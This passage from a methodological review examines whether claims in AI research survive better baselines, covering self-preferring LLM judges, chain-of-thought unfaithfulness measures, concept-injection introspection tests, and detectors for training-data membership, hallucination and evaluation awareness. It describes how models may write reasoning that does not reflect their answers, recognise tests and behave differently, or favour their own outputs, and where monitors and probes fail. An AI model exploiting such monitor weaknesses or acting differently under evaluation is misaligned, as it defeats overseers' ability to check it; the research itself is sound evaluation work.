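Showing the larger model the example in the prompt raises its score by 24.4 points, compared with 28.2 points for training on it. For the smaller model, the gains are 23.0 and 36.8 points. Training still helps more in both cases, but by much less than the comparison with the bare model suggests. The developer's fully trained version of the smaller model scores 73.4%, about the same as the original after training on one example.

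Lyu found that the scoring program overlooked correct answers outside a box, but the fault here is different. Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for the right answer anywhere in the response, and it scored the untrained model at 35.8%, almost the same as the usual program did. The untrained model was therefore mostly failing to produce the right answers, rather than writing them in the wrong place. Rewarding a readable answer evidently changed more than where the model put it, though the paper doesn't establish what else changed.

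The phrase "one training example" also needs qualification. The researchers chose the sail problem by first training the model on all 1,209 problems and looking for those on which its success varied most. Perez and colleagues' objection to hidden examples applies only weakly here, since nearly all the other problems the researchers tried gave gains of about 30 points or more. The researchers also chose which stage of training to report by its average score on the six tests, which slightly inflates the trained model's results.

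In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues state the result more carefully, and the claim is weaker, though part of the improvement remains under a demanding comparison. The abstract now includes the finding that 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500 go beyond correcting the format, as do 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained on average over six tests. They also dropped a sentence about a 27.4-point gain from training with no reward for right answers, which they had suspected was a format effect. They don't say in the abstract whether the criticism prompted these changes.

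### Language models on graph data

In the last case, the baseline is competing methods that need little compute, instead of the untrained model. In a text-attributed graph, each item has a text and links to other items, as when scientific papers cite each other. The usual task is to predict each item's category from its text, its links and the known categories of some other items. Many recent papers report record accuracy from methods built on large language models.

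*Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) compared the best such result in three studies with four methods that need little compute, using the same data and covering 24 tasks in all. These methods aren't strictly chance baselines, because they have access to all the relevant information. The comparison tests whether the language model adds anything that such a method wouldn't.

The low-compute method that came closest overall was Correct & Smooth. It starts with a simple classifier that predicts each item's category from how often words occur in its text. It then uses the errors on items with known categories to adjust the predictions for their neighbours. Finally, it averages the predictions of linked items, since these often belong to the same category. Podstawski ran 50 trials of different settings for each low-compute method and chose among them without using the test scores.

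Correct & Smooth came within three points of the best language-model method, or beat it, on 15 of the 24 tasks, and the median gap between the two was 2.3 points. Podstawski could test 22 of the differences for statistical significance, and the language-model method was significantly better on 12 tasks and significantly worse on one. The table gives five examples.

| Task | Best language-model method | Correct & Smooth | Significant difference? |
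|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, few known categories | 70.1% | 59.2% | Yes |
| PubMed, few known categories | 81.0% | 76.0% | Yes |
| Cora, from a study with no error bars | 90.6% | 89.2% | Not testable |
| Computer, many known categories | 90.5% | 90.7% | No |
| Amazon | 52.3% | 55.9% | Yes, in favour of Correct & Smooth |

The gains on Reddit and PubMed therefore stand, but many of the others shrink to a few points, which may not justify the cost of a large model. The comparison favors the language-model methods more than it may appear to, because it uses the best of several on each task. However, Podstawski did not rerun those methods, and nine of the differences are inconclusive.

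Podstawski also read the code that came with several papers and found that some of it chose settings by their test scores, the same practice that makes the best of many prompts misleading. In a reconstruction of one such procedure with simpler models, this added only 0.3 points on average and at most 0.9, so it can't explain the large gains. One paper's table has 32 baseline scores identical to those in an earlier paper, and Podstawski found no statement that they had been copied. Two papers report baseline scores 12.5 points apart for the same method on the same data split, probably because their settings differ.

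In one case, a score close to the majority-class baseline was a sign of a fault in the data. Petkar and colleagues (2026) had reported that models using only the text reached 28.7–29.7% on Cora, a network of scientific papers, and concluded that the links between papers were enough to solve the task. Always choosing the most common category gives 30.4%. Podstawski found that the released code took the texts from one copy of the dataset and the categories from another, which lists the papers in a different order, so most texts were paired with the wrong paper's category.

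A simple word-based classifier scored 29.1% with the texts and categories mismatched in this way, and 80.9% with the right pairing. If the published result came from the same code, which Podstawski couldn't confirm, the conclusion that the text of these papers contains little information about their category is wrong.

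## Which findings about model behaviour changed under a better baseline?

Claims about how a model behaves often rest on a rate, such as how often a model acting as a judge votes for its own answer. A model without the claimed behaviour may also have a rate well above zero, so zero can be the wrong baseline. Finding the right one usually takes a control experiment. Researchers have now run such experiments to test claims about biased judges, unfaithful reasoning and introspection.

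### Judges that vote for their own answers

Developers use language models as judges to compare answers in evaluations and in training. A judge that favours its own answers would distort both. Early studies measured this bias by counting how often a judge chose its own answer, which made a good model look biased simply because it wrote better answers. Later studies counted only the cases in which the judge's own answer was worse, so every vote for it was a mistake.

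Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this still leaves another explanation. A judge that got a question wrong probably can't tell which answer is right, so it may vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. A judge choosing at random would vote for its own worse answer half the time.

Their control keeps the judge, the question and the better answer the same, but swaps the judge's wrong answer for another model's equally wrong one. Let s(a, r) be the probability that the judge prefers answer a to the better answer r. If the judge's own wrong answer is a₁ and the other model's is a₂, then

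self-preference = average of [s(a₁, r) − s(a₂, r)] over the questions.

If several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers average s(a₂, r) over all of them. They then use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the result is above zero.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got 145 of the study's MMLU questions wrong. On these, it gave its own answer an average probability of 35.5%, compared with about 35.2% for other models' wrong answers. The 0.3-point difference (p = 0.418) gives no evidence that this judge favours itself, though the 35.5% would look like a strong bias if the baseline were zero. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% and other models' about 42%, a difference of 23.3 points that is far too large to be due to chance.

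Self-preference stayed significant under the control in 28 of the study's 54 combinations of judge and dataset. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect, which Roytburg and colleagues attribute to the judges' uncertainty. That average includes many cases where the judge preferred the other model's wrong answer to its own, which count as reductions of more than 100%. In the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the average reduction was about 75%, which left a self-preference of about ten points. The 89.6% figure therefore understates how much self-preference remains in those combinations.

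The control also changes which judges look biased. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to a chatbot.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
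| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge votes almost at random, and only the larger models prefer their own answers. The old measure ranked the smallest judge as the most biased and the largest as the least. Someone who used it to choose an impartial judge would have picked a model that prefers its own answers, although the larger models still make fewer mistakes overall.

On news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries about half the time, but voted for other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more often. This reversal is less certain than the results on mathematics or multiple-choice questions, because two summaries that both lose to a third can differ a lot in quality, while two wrong answers to a mathematics problem are equally wrong. The summary test also used only some of the available replacement summaries, to save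 money. A check of the method allowed only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or that came from models of similar accuracy, and produced similar but noisier results.

An earlier study found that judges favour themselves less if they reason step by step before voting. With the control in place, the evidence for this is mixed, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

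In a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven models and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this bias.

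This comparison holds the answer fixed and changes the judge, which controls for the quality of the model's answers. But it doesn't include the wrong-answer swap or label which answers are correct, so it can't separate self-preference from poor judging in the same way. A judge that ranks at random puts its own answer at 4.5 on average, so it would seem to overrate an answer that deserves seventh place and underrate one that deserves second. The last column below shows the bias that a random judge would have, calculated from the published ranks.

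| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Measured bias | Bias if it ranked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +2.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | +2.5 |

Poor judging could explain the results for the two Qwen models, but not those for Claude Opus 5 or the two GPT models. Qwen 3.8 27B would get its +0.32 if it ranked at random about an eighth of the time and otherwise agreed with the panel. Ansari and colleagues present the Qwen results as evidence that weak models favour themselves too, but they need the missing control to support that part of their conclusion.

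A judge may also like the kind of answer it writes, for example one with more detail. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions, which suggests the judges respond to style rather than authorship. The wrong-answer swap doesn't rule out a preference for a familiar style, since the replacement answer usually has a different style. The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a judge, because a model's answers gain an unfair advantage either way.

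### Reasoning that doesn't change the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. Faithfulness matters for safety because people read the reasoning to check what a model is doing.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) measured unfaithfulness by how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, they argued, the model didn't need the reasoning and may have written it to justify an answer it would have given anyway. They tested a family of Anthropic models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. Plotted against model size, the measure formed a V, falling until 13 billion parameters and then rising. This suggested that only models of middling ability reason faithfully. If so, anyone who needed trustworthy explanations might have to avoid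 the most capable models.

The measure has an obvious constant-policy baseline. A model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning every time, so it counts as completely unfaithful, whatever it writes. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, therefore measured how often a model picks the same letter, without reasoning, after someone shuffles the options. They divided by this rate:

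normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling).

The result isn't a percentage and can be well above 1. The table shows four invented models on questions with four options, assuming that reasoning doesn't change which answers a model knows.

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
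|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows half, guesses the rest | 62.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |

With the correction, the first model gets the same value as a guesser, as intended. But in every row the normalised value is exactly four times the accuracy. A model that knows an answer chooses it both times, so the letter it gives changes when the options are reordered. The normalised measure can therefore rise with a model's ability even if its reasoning doesn't change.

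Bentham and colleagues tested three families of open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In the small Pythia models, unfaithfulness followed a V-shaped curve like the one in the original study, but with its low point at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The correction made the V much shallower. In the Llama 2 family, unfaithfulness rose with size both before and after the correction. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend on its own.

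As a more direct check, they shuffled the options between the run without reasoning and the run with it, and counted an answer as the same only if the model picked the same content, whatever its letter. The table shows the results on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer, options in the same order | Same answer, options shuffled between runs |
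|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 25% | 100% | 23% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 25% | 84% | 25% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 25% | 38% | 23% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25% | 32% | 22% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 56% | 65% | 52% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 75% | 77% | 75% |

All the Pythia models score at chance on these questions. The apparent difference between the smallest and the largest comes entirely from how strongly each favours a particular answer letter. On TruthfulQA, where the stored options list the correct answer first, the smallest model scored 100% without reasoning. The left side of the V-shaped Pythia curve is therefore not evidence about faithfulness.

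The Llama 2 trend isn't due to a preference for particular answer letters, but the last column nearly matches accuracy. Across all the models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised measure, compared with 2.5% for the original one. Bentham and colleagues conclude that any use of changed answers to measure faithfulness is risky. A model that can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning may still describe its method accurately when asked.

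Part of the original claim is unaffected. Bentham and colleagues could not test the Anthropic models, whose smaller versions may not have favoured particular letters. Lanham and colleagues also used addition problems, which have no letters to favour. On these, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed its answer most often, as in the original study. But only three sizes of Llama 2 were available, so a lower share of unchanged answers at the middle size is weak evidence of a V-shaped trend.

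*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares measures of faithfulness with human judgments, using about 1,300 pieces of reasoning from four models that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Most of the detectors tested used only a model's text and answers, unlike probes for lying or evaluation awareness, which use its internal activity. The baseline was whether the final answer was wrong.

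People labelled 45% of the reasoning behind wrong answers as unfaithful, but 14% of the reasoning behind correct ones. Wrong answers made up 69% of the unfaithful cases and 29% of the faithful ones. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gives an AUROC of about 0.70, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is a half plus half the difference between these two shares. The table gives the published results for the 633 cases on which the researchers could compare all the methods.

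| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to judge the reasoning | 0.771 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 |
| Effect of removing a step, used in reverse | 0.651 |
| Number of steps not supported by earlier ones | 0.569 |
| Effect of removing a step, used as intended | 0.349 |

The step-removal method deletes one step of the reasoning at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the reasoning, and that the reasoning is therefore faithful. But in the human labels, larger changes tended to go with unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while an answer that rests on a made-up argument is more easily changed. Even if large changes are taken as a sign of unfaithfulness, the measure doesn't beat the baseline,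 though it may be about as good, since the gap of 0.045 could be due to chance.

This baseline needs an answer key, so nobody could use it to monitor a model on new problems. It shows that a detector can score well above 0.5 merely by recognising wrong answers. To rule this out, the researchers scored wrong and correct answers separately. For correct answers, three of the purpose-built metrics reached 0.63 to 0.67, with step removal again in reverse, and the language model judge reached 0.83. For wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning is, none of the purpose-built metrics was detectably better than chance, though the intervals are wide enough that a modest effect is possible. The judge still reached 0.68, so it does more than recognise wrong answers, and a claim that a language model can detect some unfaithful reasoning still holds under this control.

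### Concepts injected into a model

If models could report accurately on their own internal states, developers could learn what a model was doing by asking it. But models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can describe internal states convincingly without any access to their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested Claude models by changing their internal activity and asking whether they noticed.

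Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by each of 50 words, and recorded its activity just before it answered. Subtracting the average activity for other words gave a list of numbers representing each concept. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one. Starting just before this question, Lindsey added the numbers for one concept to the activity at one of the model's layers, which are its successive processing stages.

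A response counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. Judging that rate requires knowing how the same model responds without an injection and how injections affect its answers in general.

In the false-alarm control, researchers ask the model the same question but inject nothing. The publicly available Claude models reported an injected thought in 0 of 100 such trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The control matters more for models that were not trained to be assistants, which raised so many false alarms that none had a success rate above its false-alarm rate.

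The "yes"-bias control tests whether an injection makes a model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. These questions may be too easy, though. An injection could make a model more likely to agree with strange claims about itself, while the model still answers "no" when asked whether people can breathe underwater.

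Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and added harder controls. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent responses, depending on the layer. There were no false alarms, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%. Its rate of reporting injections is therefore clearly above the false-alarm rate at the strongest layers but not at the weakest.

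The harder controls kept the form of the prompt, including the statement that half the trials were real, but changed the question. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said it could feel hands in 29% of coherent responses and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Without an injection, it always answered "no" to the question about the cow. So injections make this model agree with strange claims, which the unrelated questions had mostly failed to reveal. But it reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remained.

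In another control, Qwen was asked whether a different model, described in a transcript, had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it said "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. At some early layers, it said "yes" much more often about itself. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states.

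They have since revised that reading, because the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself with a similarly long prompt, its reports at the early layers fell to about the same level as those for the other model, so the length or layout of the prompt could explain the gap. When they used a short prompt about another model, "yes" answers were much more common than with the long one, but often still less common than when the prompt was about Qwen itself. This still gives some support for direct access, though they are now less confident in it. The questions about hands and the cow don't have this problem, because their prompts are about as short as the original.

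The remaining effect is also narrower than the ability to read one's own thoughts. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at middle or later layers. They conclude that the model detects something unusual without identifying what it is. On this view, it often names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

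Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ended the injection even earlier. They injected a concept only while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking the model about it. Any effect therefore had to come from what the model had stored. They measured the probability the model gave to "yes" rather than collecting written answers.

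| Prompt | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document arguing that models can introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document alone barely raised the false-alarm rate, so agreement with the document doesn't fully explain the 39.9%. Random noise of the same strength as the injections also had almost no effect. However, injections changed the answers to factual questions that the model was unsure about, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on these questions was 25.8 points, compared with 39.1 on the question about injections, but with several prompts the factual answers changed more than the answer about injections. Injections may therefore work partly by changing any answer the model is unsure about.

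There is better evidence that some information specific to the concept remains. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, shuffled the list each time and read the answer from the model's late layers. With the best of 24 prompts, the answer was "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, and "death" 89% of the time when that was. It was never "cats" or "bread" when those were injected. This shows that the model stores information about most of the concepts but, as the researchers accept, it doesn't show that the model recognises them as injected.

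The effect of the prompt also varies between models. The document that helped the Qwen model lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It is also unclear whether models can tell a change to their internal activity from an odd input. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models that detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to their input text. That finding would fit a general ability to notice anomalies, which is less than most people mean by introspection.

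## Which detectors failed to beat a baseline that never consults the model?

A model's reports about itself are hard to verify, so many researchers instead use detectors that analyse its internal activity or output probabilities. These detectors are meant to reveal whether a model is lying, saw a text in training, or recognises a test. Researchers test them on examples of two classes, such as lies and honest answers. The classes usually also differ in wording, length, date or format, so a detector can score well by picking up those differences, which anyone could find by reading the text.

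A blind baseline measures how accurately answers can be classified from their text alone. If counting words separates lies from honest answers as well as a lie detector does, the detector's score isn't evidence that it has found anything in the model. The detector may still be detecting something other than length, and comparing lies with honest answers of the same length would help test this.

Beating a blind baseline can also be weak evidence. A model's internal activity encodes the text it has just processed, so a detector with access to that activity may beat a word-counting program only because it has a better representation of the text. The fairest blind baseline is a text classifier about as capable as the detector and trained on the same labelled examples.

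### Training-data detection

Developers rarely publish their training data, which makes membership inference hard to test. Researchers have mostly collected "members" from sources they believed a model had trained on, and "non-members" from texts that appeared too late to be in the training data. WikiMIA, for example, takes members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

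Das and colleagues built three blind detectors for such datasets. The simplest extracts every date in a text and predicts "member" if they all fall before a cutoff, since texts rarely mention specific future dates. A bag-of-words classifier learns from 80% of the texts which words are more common in members, and is tested on the rest. The third looks for short strings of words or characters that occur much more often in members, and predicts "member" if a text contains any of them.

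Some of the published results are AUROCs. Others are true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of members a detector flags when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% or 5% of non-members. An uninformative detector would flag the same percentage of members as non-members.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published method | Blind detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found, 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
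| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found, 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found, 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found, 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found, 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

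On WikiMIA, even the date detector found 52.3% of the members, more than the best published method. Three of the other margins are under one point, which is too small to establish which detector is better. But even if the detectors are tied, the text alone could explain the published method's result.

The BookMIA result is less clear than the table suggests. The dataset contains several excerpts from each book, so a classifier can learn character names from some excerpts and recognise them in others. When Das and colleagues split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test texts, the blind AUROC fell to 0.803, below the published 0.880. The published method may therefore have found some information about the model, although a better text classifier might close the gap.

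Some of these datasets already included attempts to remove the clues. The non-members in LAION-MI were foreign captions translated into English, filtered to keep those that a classifier found hard to tell from members. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as non-breaking spaces, so a caption that contained one was almost certainly a member. The books in the Gutenberg dataset were matched by year of publication, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces between the two collections. Using only the text of the books, the blind detector found 16.6% of the members, slightly less than the published method but far more than 1%.

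Even papers from consecutive months differ in vocabulary. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4".

A random split solves the problem without anyone having to find the clues. If a developer shuffles a collection of texts, trains a model on one part and holds out the rest, the two parts differ only by chance, so every blind detector has an expected AUROC of 0.5. The Pile, a large public collection of text, has an official test set of this kind, and DataComp-LM includes language models trained on random subsets of a larger pool. Most DataComp-LM models were trained on a filtered subset, so researchers need to apply the same filter to the held-out texts.

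This works only for models whose developers held out such a set. A method that passes on an open model may still fail when someone uses it to check whether a particular book was in a commercial model's training data.

Das and colleagues also cite two other 2024 studies that noticed the difference in dates between WikiMIA's two classes and showed that some methods fail when both classes come from the same period. One of these studies deliberately widened the gap in dates, and the methods' scores rose with it.

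### Hallucination detection

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Many detectors look for signs that the model was uncertain. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal activity differs between repeated answers.

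*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses answer length as a baseline for these methods. The table gives average AUROCs over three sets of factual questions, for two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
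| Variation in length between ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of the answer itself | 0.671 | 0.693 |

The paper concludes that length can rival the complex methods, but only the last row, the length of the answer itself, is a blind baseline. The other two length measures require ten more answers from the model, and the variation between those answers is information about the model. Semantic entropy beats the blind baseline on both models, by 0.10 and 0.04. Eigenscore beats it on Llama but ties with it on Mistral, where Eigenscore's correlation with length is 0.89. The comparison therefore weakens the case for some methods, but not for semantic entropy.

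The way researchers labelled answers increased the effect of length on earlier results. They often counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with a reference answer. In this study, answers of more than 100 tokens (word pieces) consistently failed that test, even when they were correct, so a detector that mostly tracked length looked good. With labels from a language model, which agreed much better with human raters, perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on one set of questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop, dividing the loss by the new score. Relative to the old score, the drop is 31%, but it removes about three quarters of the margin over 0.5. Nearly all the other scores on Mistral fell too, including Eigenscore's, which went from 0.873 to 0.669 on the same questions. On Llama, 7 of 18 scores rose.

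*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The paper's blind baseline, which measures how much the wording of the two answers overlaps, reached 0.98 on HaluEval. This is about the same as the 0.973 that Namjoo and colleagues got from six features of the answers. DRIFT, the paper's new detector, was trained on changes in activity between the model's layers and scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

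On HaluBench, where the prompts don't include the answers, DRIFT and an older trained detector called SAPLMA both scored 0.91. In the paper's text, the blind baseline is about 0.50 for such datasets, but in the main table it is 0.77 for this one. Both detectors beat even the higher figure by 0.14, which is fairly good evidence that they use more than word overlap. However, they learned from labelled examples and the blind baseline did not, so a text classifier with the same training might come closer to their scores. Many of the other detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.68, below the blind baseline's 0.77.

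The most negative result is on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to documents the model was given. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57, none significantly above chance. But their main table lists 0.78 for a detector that measures how much the model's internal activity varies between ten answers. They don't explain the conflict, so it is safer to conclude that almost all the detectors scored near chance.

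The test may also have been too small to detect a modest ability. If the scores come from the held-out fifth of the data, they are based on about 100 answers, and an uninformative detector could have an AUROC from 0.38 to 0.62. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 would then miss significance about half the time.

One recent detector has done better. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) look for values that an agent invents, such as a departure date when the user asked only for a flight to Sydney. They added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The adapter processes each tool call as the model writes it, then predicts whether the call contains an invented value.

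The main comparison is with a text-only judge, a Qwen model of the same size trained on the same 16,000 examples. This is close to the ideal blind baseline. The adapter reached an AUROC of 0.966 and the judge 0.915. A check for whether each value appears in the conversation reached only 0.670, because about half of the invented values also appear there in some other role. The table divides the tool calls into four equal groups by length.

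| Length of the tool call | Adapter | Text-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 51–89 characters | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 characters | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 characters | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 characters | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The adapter leads in every group, so length doesn't explain its advantage, but each group has about 75 calls, so the smallest gap could be due to chance. The lead also depends on the model and the tools. With unfamiliar tools, the adapter scored 0.925 and the judge 0.884 on Qwen. On a model based on Llama, they scored 0.649 and 0.630, a difference within the margin of error.

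The adapter also processes the conversation, so it may win just by judging the text better. This makes Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's explanation, that it wins by reading the model's uncertainty, less clear. A simple classifier trained on the unmodified model's activity scored only 0.782, well below the text-only judge.

The researchers also took the adapter's internal state from a case with an invented value and inserted it into a correct case just before the verdict. This changed the verdict 96% of the time. But replacing the internal state just before the answer would affect almost any classifier, including one that only judged the text. A more informative test would give the adapter tool calls written by a different model. If the adapter did equally well on those, it would not need the first model's uncertainty.

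### Descriptions of internal activity

Some methods try to put a target model's internal activity into words. They record the activity while the model reads a text, insert it into a second model, and ask the second model questions about it. Patchscopes inserts the activity for a single token and needs no training when both models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activity for the whole text and trains the second model to answer questions about it.

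Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested LIT and Patchscopes on six tasks from earlier work, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Their blind baseline gives the second model the text itself and the same question. With Llama 3.1 8B as both models, the baseline averaged 64% correct, LIT 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

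Of LIT's 12 individual comparisons with the baseline, three favoured LIT significantly and three favoured the baseline. All three of LIT's wins were on questions about athletes. When naming an athlete's sport with Llama, for example, it scored 84% against the baseline's 76%. LIT may have found extra information in these cases, or its additional training may have helped it answer such questions.

A second experiment shows how a method could use the internal activity and still reveal nothing new. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activity, then had an ordinary model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This approach roughly matched LIT on most tasks. The activity contains enough of the text to answer many questions, so LIT's answers could come from the text plus what the second model already knows.

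To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers designed a task where one model has learned facts that the other hasn't. The descriptions were supposed to be of the first model, but they often reflected the second model's knowledge. Such methods may still be able to reveal a model's knowledge, but testing them requires facts that the target model has learned and that the second model can't infer from the text.

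### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use, which would make safety evaluations misleading. Researchers look for this ability by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test questions from ordinary requests. But test questions often have a rigid format that ordinary requests rarely share, such as four lettered options.

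Using Llama 3.1 8B, Devbunova (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts separately in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* The ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Devbunova had another model rewrite some of them in the format of benchmark questions. The casually formatted evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on actual benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt.

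| Prompts | Standard probe: labelled "evaluation" | Paired probe: labelled "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe evidently responds to format. Length can't explain its success in training, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests. A formal tone doesn't explain the 94.5% either, since the probe labelled almost none of the requests "evaluation" when rewriting changed only their tone.

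The paired probe may have learned to recognise the datasets, although Devbunova interprets its success as recognising the purpose of a prompt. Its training examples came from the same four sources as its test prompts. The opening lines of a dialogue differ from chatbot requests in length and style, and little about them would indicate to a model that it is being tested. The probe also labelled none of the 920 prompts from two well-known safety tests as "evaluation". The paper reports no text-only classifier for the paired data, and if one did about as well, the 7.2% would not be evidence of evaluation awareness.

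Asking models directly whether they are being tested leads to a similar problem. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models judge whether conversations came from a test. On ordinary data, 24 of them beat chance, and the highest AUROC was 0.714. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.644 to 0.491 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models called nearly everything in benchmark format a test. The best model still reached 0.622 on these prompts, so format doesn't account for every model's performance.

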